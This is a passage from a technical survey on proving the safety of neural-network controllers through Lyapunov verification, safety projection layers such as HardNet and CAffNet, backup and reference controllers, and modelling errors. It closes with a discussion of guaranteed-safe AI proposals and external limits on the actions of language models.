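is negative definite whenever the system can move from region j to region i. Formulas with constants need linear and constant terms in V as well. There are at most K² such conditions, however long the system runs, and standard convex optimization software can look for all the matrices together. If it finds them, the system is stable. If it doesn't, the system may still be stable, because a different kind of function might work.

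Li and colleagues use the same idea for networks, and V can itself be a network. They choose a box around the target, a threshold ρ and a rate κ between 0 and 1. For every state in the box with V below ρ, the verifier α,β-CROWN has to prove that the next state stays in the box and that its V is at most 1 − κ times the current V. Every starting state in the box with V below ρ then leads to the target. For a simulated quadrotor moving in two dimensions, training directly with the verifier's bounds produced a controller that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

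These proofs are easiest with few state variables. The competition's safety tasks for whole control systems have between two and six. Splitting each side of a box into 32 parts gives 1,024 smaller boxes with two variables and about a billion with six, although verifiers are designed to split only where necessary.

An explicit controller also loses much of its advantage if the machine it controls isn't piecewise affine. A pendulum's motion depends on the sine of its angle, so the combined system of pendulum and controller is curved even if the controller has only five regions. Linear programmes then no longer give exact answers, and the engineer needs a tool such as α,β-CROWN, which bounds a sine with straight lines much as it bounds a ReLU unit.

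### From the model to the world

All these proofs depend on assumptions about what the model receives and how the machine behaves. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) study an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second that must follow the centreline. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from pictures taken by a camera on the wing, and a controller steers by these estimates. The standard version of their method assumes that the controller knows the true state, so its proofs don't cover errors in the estimates.

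Lin and colleagues instead set a bound on these errors and look for the most harmful ones within it. They point out that a wide enough bound will always cover every error that occurs, but that a wider bound leaves fewer provably safe starting states. The engineer still has to choose the bound from measurements, and the guarantee no longer applies if the real errors exceed it.

A model with few regions can still predict poorly. A solver could find the exact largest output of the 12-piece models that Bemporad fitted to air-pollution data, but those models did worse on unseen data than always predicting the average.

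## Combining a neural network with a safety layer or a reference controller

By adding a safety layer, an engineer can get a guarantee without proving anything about the network itself. This much simpler component changes any network command that would break a stated limit, so a proof about the layer holds whatever weights the network has.

### Moving a command to the nearest safe one

Suppose a trolley runs along a rail towards a wall at the 10-metre mark. Each second its position p increases by its speed v, and its speed changes by the command u, which must lie between −1 and 1:

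p⁺ = p + v, v⁺ = v + u.

If the largest allowed command is 1 and the network proposes u = 1.4, the safety layer applies 1. Moving a point to the nearest allowed one is called projection. With a single command, projection clips it to an interval. A ReLU network with a clipped output is still piecewise affine.

The wall is harder to handle, because braking takes time. At p = 5 and v = 3, the trolley is well short of the wall. Yet even with full braking, its next positions are 8, 10 and 11, so no command can prevent a crash. The layer therefore has to keep the trolley out of such states in the first place. After k seconds of full braking, the trolley is at p + kv − k(k − 1)/2, so it can avoid the wall exactly when

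p + kv − k(k − 1)/2 ≤ 10 for k = 0, 1, 2, …

Each of these inequalities is affine in p and v. Together they define a control invariant set, meaning that from every state in the set, some allowed command (here, full braking) leads to another state in the set.

Suppose the trolley is at p = 3 with v = 2, and the network proposes u = 1. The next state would be p = 5 and v = 3, which is outside the set. The largest command that keeps the trolley inside is 2/3, so the layer applies 2/3 instead. If the trolley then brakes fully, its positions are 5, 7.67, 9.33 and 10, and it just avoids the wall.

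Karg and Lucia propose the same correction for linear systems with any number of commands. For a system x⁺ = Ax + Bu, the layer solves

minimize ‖u − u_NN‖² subject to C(Ax + Bu) ≤ c and Du ≤ d,

where u_NN is the network's proposal, the first set of inequalities keeps the next state in the invariant set, and the second keeps the commands within their limits. This is a quadratic programme (QP), an optimization problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. It has one variable for each command, while model predictive control (MPC) with a seven-step horizon has seven. If the system starts in the set and the model is exact, the QP has a solution at every step, so the limits hold forever. The guarantee doesn't include reaching the target. A trolley that stops halfway and stays there obeys every limit.

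Finding the invariant set can be the hardest part. Karg and Lucia point out that the corners of an explicit MPC controller's regions provide one, but a network is most attractive when there are too many regions to compute. In their tests, they only clipped the command to its range and did not project onto an invariant set.

They instead estimated the safe starting states from 20,000 simulations, by fitting an ellipsoid that excluded every start that led to a violation. The ellipsoid covered 70.5% of the exact controller's safe starting states for the two masses on springs, and 53.3% for the pendulum. In fresh simulations, no start inside the ellipsoids failed. A standard statistical bound then gives a probability of at least 98.5% for the masses and 97.0% for the pendulum that a run stays within its limits. A more flexible boundary covered 98.3% and 83.1% of the safe states, but almost 2%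 of the starts inside it failed.

### Building the limits into the network

Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, make the correction the last layer of the network, so that training takes it into account. For a single inequality a·y ≤ b, the layer changes the network's raw output f to

y = f − a max(0, a·f − b)/‖a‖².

If the raw output f already satisfies the inequality, the layer leaves it unchanged. Suppose the first of two outputs must be at least as large as the second, and f is (3, 5). Then a is (−1, 1), b is 0 and a·f is 2, which exceeds b, so the layer subtracts (−1, 1) and returns (4, 4). Both a and b can depend on the network's input.

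With several inequalities, finding the nearest allowed point usually requires solving an optimization problem. HardNet instead uses a direct formula that changes the output so that each violated constraint is exactly at its limit and the values of the others stay the same. The result is allowed but isn't always the nearest allowed point. The formula works only if some output satisfies all the constraints and the constraints are linearly independent. A robot with two commands can therefore have at most two constraints, each with a lower and an upper limit.

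Under these conditions, the limits hold for every input, even before training. Min and Azizan also prove that the layer doesn't reduce what networks can approximate, as long as the target function obeys the limits. The limits can also improve accuracy where there are no training data. In one experiment, they trained on inputs between −1.2 and 1.2 and tested between −2 and 2. The mean squared error was 0.16 for HardNet and 1.85 for a plain network.

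To turn an obstacle into an inequality for the commands, engineers use a control barrier function h, which is positive in the interior of the safe set and zero on its boundary. They require

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

so the machine may approach the boundary, but ever more slowly. Take a simpler trolley whose command u is its speed. With h = 10 − p, the rule becomes u ≤ α(10 − p). If α is 0.1, the trolley may travel at up to 0.5 metres per second when it is 5 metres from the wall. The rule is affine in the commands whenever the machine's motion is, even if the motion depends on the state in a nonlinear way.

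Min and Azizan tested this on a simulated wheeled robot that has to avoid two elliptical obstacles:

| Controller | Cost | Largest violation | Computing time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple controller with a QP filter | 948 | 0 | 579 |
| Plain network | 422 | 157.6 | 0.23 |
| Network trained with a penalty for violations | 480 | 6.9 | 0.22 |
| HardNet | 519 | 0 | 2.7 |

The penalty removes most of the violation, while HardNet removes all of it and has a 45% lower cost over the route than the filter. The cost comparison gives HardNet an advantage, because it was trained to reduce the cost over the whole route, whereas the filter corrects a simple controller designed without obstacles.

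### More constraints than commands

*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes HardNet's limit on the number of constraints. If the raw output breaks a constraint, the layer computes a point for every group of constraints no larger than the number of outputs, where all constraints in the group hold with equality. It discards the points that break any other constraint and returns the remaining one closest to the raw output. If every command has an upper and a lower limit, the allowed set has corners. These are all among the computed points, so at least one point always remains.

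The number of groups grows quickly with the number of constraints. In one test, each problem was to find five numbers that minimize a function, subject to five inequalities and three equations. An equation counts as two inequalities, so there were 11 constraints and 1,023 groups. For 1,000 such problems, a standard solver took 25.7 seconds and CAffNet took 1.3 seconds. HardNet took 0.002 seconds but violated almost every equation, because there were too many constraints for its guarantee to apply. A lighter version of CAffNet, CAffNet-Lite, tries only single constraints and groups of the largest size. This reduced the number of groups to 473 and the time to 0.7 seconds.

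CAffNet's average cost was −0.343, close to the solver's −0.349. Satisfying every constraint does not guarantee a good solution, however. A version built on a transformer, the type of network used in language models, also satisfied them all, but its cost was −0.158, slightly worse than the plain network's −0.176.

Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, use CAffNet-Lite for control and let a network choose α for each state. They tested it on a point that moves in a plane with three obstacles. The cost measures how far the commands depart from those of a simple controller that ignores the obstacles:

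| Controller | α | Cost | Constraints violated | Computing time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QP filter | 0.1 | 1,095 | 0% | 14.5 |
| QP filter | 10 | 379 | 0% | 13.6 |
| Plain network | learned | 19,000,000 | 2.7% | 0.4 |
| HardNet | learned | 502,000 | 3.0% | 7.0 |
| CAffNet | learned | 226 | 0% | 11.3 |
| CAffNet-Lite | learned | 226 | 0% | 11.3 |

With α at 0.1, the filter was so restrictive that the point never reached its goal. Choosing a better α cut the filter's cost by about two thirds, and learning α reduced it further, although the cost varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 95).

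The two versions of CAffNet perform the same here because they are the same method when there are only two commands. Both try every group of one or two constraints, and no larger groups are needed. The lighter version saves work only with three or more commands, and even then the saving can be modest. With three commands and ten constraints, it tries 130 groups instead of 175. In this test, the lighter version was also only about 17% faster than the better filter.

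Zhao and colleagues prove that the system never leaves the safe set if the barrier function is valid and some command satisfies all the inequalities in every state. For the three obstacles, they assume that the barrier functions are valid. The proof also applies to a controller that reacts continuously, whereas a computer holds each command for a short time. If the learned α is 20 per second and the simpler trolley is half a metre from the wall, the rule allows a speed of 10 metres per second. Holding that command for a tenth of a second would move the trolley one metre, twice the distance to the wall. A learned α therefore needs an upper limit that suits the computer's update rate.

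### Adding the layer after training

An engineer who already has a trained network might want to add a safety layer without retraining it. In *CAffNet*, Zhao and colleagues tried this on a wheeled robot with three obstacles, and the robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached its goal. Their second paper shows how this can happen. A network trained with only a penalty for violations headed for a gap between two obstacles, and the robot was already trapped when the added safety filter intervened. A network trained with the layer went around the gap. The paper reports that networks with an added filter got stuck more often, but gives no counts.

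Training with the layer can also worsen performance. On the wheeled-robot task, CAffNet broke no limits, but its cost was almost twice that of the plain network, which hit an obstacle.

### What the guarantee adds to the running time

Mestres, Cortés and Sontag (2025), in *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations*, timed several controllers on the task of moving a point to a target past obstacles. Their network takes the coefficients of the inequalities as its inputs instead of the state of the machine. One trained network can therefore serve any machine with no more commands and constraints than it was trained for. These are the average times per command in milliseconds:

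| Controller | 2 commands, 2 constraints | 10 commands, 10 constraints | Guaranteed to obey the constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.05 | 0.68 | No |
| HardNet | 0.20 | 0.82 | Yes |
| QP | 1.72 | 2.38 | Yes |
| Controller the network imitates, computed exactly | 4.7 | 18.1 | Yes |

The plain network was the fastest, and it avoided the obstacles in all the simulations shown. But with two commands, it only came close to the target, while HardNet reached it. HardNet's layer added only about 0.15 milliseconds in both cases to provide its guarantee. The QP was slower, but it could still compute more than 400 commands per second, which is enough for many machines.

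Mestres and colleagues point out that such layers can also make commands less smooth. Their own formula gives commands that vary smoothly with the state, as does a plain network with smooth units that imitates it. HardNet's projection introduces kinks, and CAffNet's commands can jump when a different candidate becomes the closest. Mestres and colleagues leave open how to build a network that is smooth, obeys hard limits and can still approximate any suitable function.

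### Handing over to a readable controller

The system can also replace the network with a simple backup controller instead of adjusting an unsafe command. Control engineers call this the Simplex architecture. At each step, the system checks whether the network's command would lead to a state from which the backup can still keep the machine safe. If not, the backup takes over until the network's commands pass the check again.

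A PWA controller with few regions works well as the backup. If the machine is also piecewise affine, engineers can look for a piecewise-quadratic Lyapunov function V and use the states where V is below some threshold as the safe set. The safety proof then involves only the backup and the check, so the network can be of any size.

For the trolley with brakes, the backup can be full braking. At p = 3 and v = 2, the network's proposal of 1 fails the check, so the backup applies −1, whereas projection would have applied 2/3. The trolley slows to v = 1, the network's next proposal of 1 passes, and a second later the backup brakes again, so the ride is safe but jerky. Min and Azizan make a related criticism of backup policies in reinforcement learning. Gradient-based training usually can't take account of the switch to the backup, so the network doesn't learn to avoid it, and performance often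 suffers.

This design makes only part of the system readable. Someone who reads the backup's formulas knows what the machine will do in an emergency, but not why the network produces particular commands the rest of the time.

### Keeping the network close to a stable controller

The network can also stay in control if it never departs far from a controller known to be stable. Take the system x⁺ = 2x + u, which diverges when u is 0. The reference controller u = −1.5x halves the state at every step. If the network's command differs from the reference by at most 0.1, then

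|x⁺| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.1,

and the state shrinks until |x| is about 0.2. It may never get closer, because a constant error of 0.1 holds it at exactly 0.2. To reach the target, the error also has to shrink as x does. If it is at most 0.3|x|, for example, then |x⁺| ≤ 0.8|x| and the state converges to zero.

Fabiani and Goulart (2021), in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, prove a general version for linear systems, with MPC as the reference. Under MPC, a Lyapunov function V falls to at most γ times its value at each step, with γ below 1. The network's error can add at most sLē to V, where ē is the largest error, s converts an error in the command into an error in the state, and L limits how fast V can change. Let c be the largest value for which every state with V ≤ c is within the limits. If

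ē < (ρ − γ)c/(sL)

for some ρ between γ and 1, the system stays within its limits and V falls to at most ρ times its value at each step until the state is near the target.

Close to the target, the reference controller is a single linear formula. It shrinks any state to at most ςλᵏ times its original size after k steps. The state converges to the target if the error is zero there and has a slope below −λ ln λ/(s′ς), where s′ is another conversion factor. In the example, λ is 0.5 and s′ and ς are both 1, so the limit on the slope is 0.35. The true limit is 0.5, so some stable controllers fail the theorem's condition.

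Fabiani and Goulart compute the largest error and the largest slope exactly with two mixed-integer linear programmes (MILPs), which don't require a list of the MPC controller's regions. They tested six systems of two to four connected masses, using networks with 41 to 73 units. The limits from the theorem are in brackets:

| System | Regions in the explicit controller | Largest error | Largest slope of the error | Solver time (seconds) |
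|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,235 | 0.002 (1.52) | 0.17 (0.19) | 22 |
| B | 9,161 | 0.007 (1.78) | 0.02 (0.21) | 225 |
| C | Not computed within an hour | 0.283 (1.00) | 1.49 (0.14) | 1,457 |
| D | Not computed within an hour | 0.009 (0.72) | 0.04 (0.12) | 868 |
| E | Not computed within an hour | 0.007 (0.71) | 0.001 (0.12) | 1,119 |
| F | Not computed within an hour | 0.031 (0.47) | 0.80 (0.10) | 3,497 |

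All six networks meet the condition on the largest error, most of them by a wide margin. Networks C and F fail the condition on the slope, so the theorem only guarantees that they get close to the target. Yet in 1,000 simulations of each system, the average cost of all six controllers differed from that of MPC by about 0.01% or less. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a controller is bad.

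Passing the test also guarantees only that V falls by at least 0.01% per step, because Fabiani and Goulart set ρ to 0.9999, which makes the limits on the error as loose as possible. They also estimated c and L numerically, so the limits in the table are not strictly proved.

The reference could be a PWA controller that a person can read, rather than MPC with thousands of regions. A network would add a correction, and a layer would clip that correction to a narrow range. In the one-variable example, clipping it to ±0.1 or ±0.3|x|, whichever is narrower, guarantees convergence without any MILP. A reader would then know every command to within 0.1, but the network couldn't repair a flaw in the reference that needs a correction of more than 0.1.

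### When the model of the machine is wrong

All these guarantees rely on a model of the machine. Suppose the trolley's brakes are worn and reduce its speed by 0.8 per second instead of 1. At p = 4 and v = 3, the layer's inequalities hold, but with full braking the trolley's next positions are 7, 9.2 and 10.6, so it hits the wall. A position sensor that reads half a metre too low has a similar effect. When the sensor reads 4, the trolley is at 4.5, and even with normal brakes it would stop at 10.5, past the wall.

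Engineers can allow for such errors by assuming weaker brakes or a closer wall. Each allowance leaves fewer acceptable states, as with the taxiing aircraft that Lin and colleagues studied. With brakes of 0.8, a trolley with v = 3 has to start braking at p = 2.8 instead of p = 4.

The layer also doesn't protect against hazards missing from its constraints. In *CAffNet*, Zhao and colleagues warn that their guarantees don't ensure that the constraints are complete, and that relying too much on the guarantees could lead to unsafe behaviour if the constraints omit a relevant hazard. For example, if a person steps onto the rail at the 6-metre mark, the trolley's inequalities still allow it to continue to 10 metres.

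### Guarantees for general-purpose AI

Some researchers want guarantees of this kind for AI in general. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI systems may soon be at least as safety-critical as critical infrastructure and should meet standards at least as strict. Above some threshold of risk or capability, developers would have to show that a system is safe, with evidence strong enough to justify high confidence.

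The proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues has the same components as the trolley's safety layer. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, as the equations for p and v do. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, such as p ≤ 10. A verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that others can check. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that this research could plausibly produce systems that have such guarantees and remain competitive with AI that lacks them.

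The main objection is that nobody knows how to write the specification for a language model. The same explanation of how to pick a lock may help a locksmith's apprentice or a burglar, so no condition on the text alone can separate the two cases. A world model would have to include who is reading and what they will do next. Software can check simpler rules, such as a list of forbidden phrases, but a fraudulent letter can avoid every phrase on the list.

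One could train a second network to classify text as harmful or harmless, then prove that it classifies every output of the first network as harmless. The proof would rule out harmful outputs only to the extent that the classifier is accurate. Engineers can check an aircraft's estimated position against its true position, but there is often no agreed answer against which to check a classification of harm.

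Guarantees are more realistic for what an AI system does than for what it writes. Suppose a language model handles a company's payments. A daily limit of €1,000 on total payments is an affine inequality, and an ordinary program between the model and the bank can enforce it whatever the model outputs. This caps the company's daily loss from these payments, although the model could still send €900 to a fraudster.

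The experiments with safety layers and reference controllers resemble the payment limit much more than judging text. They have at most ten commands, their dangers are obstacles and limits on quantities such as position and speed, and the equations of motion are known. They therefore provide little evidence that developers could meet the burden of proof that Dalrymple and colleagues propose for a general-purpose system. Someone who considers systems above the threshold dangerous enough may still want to impose that burden, because if no developer can produce the evidence, the requirement would in effect ban those systems.
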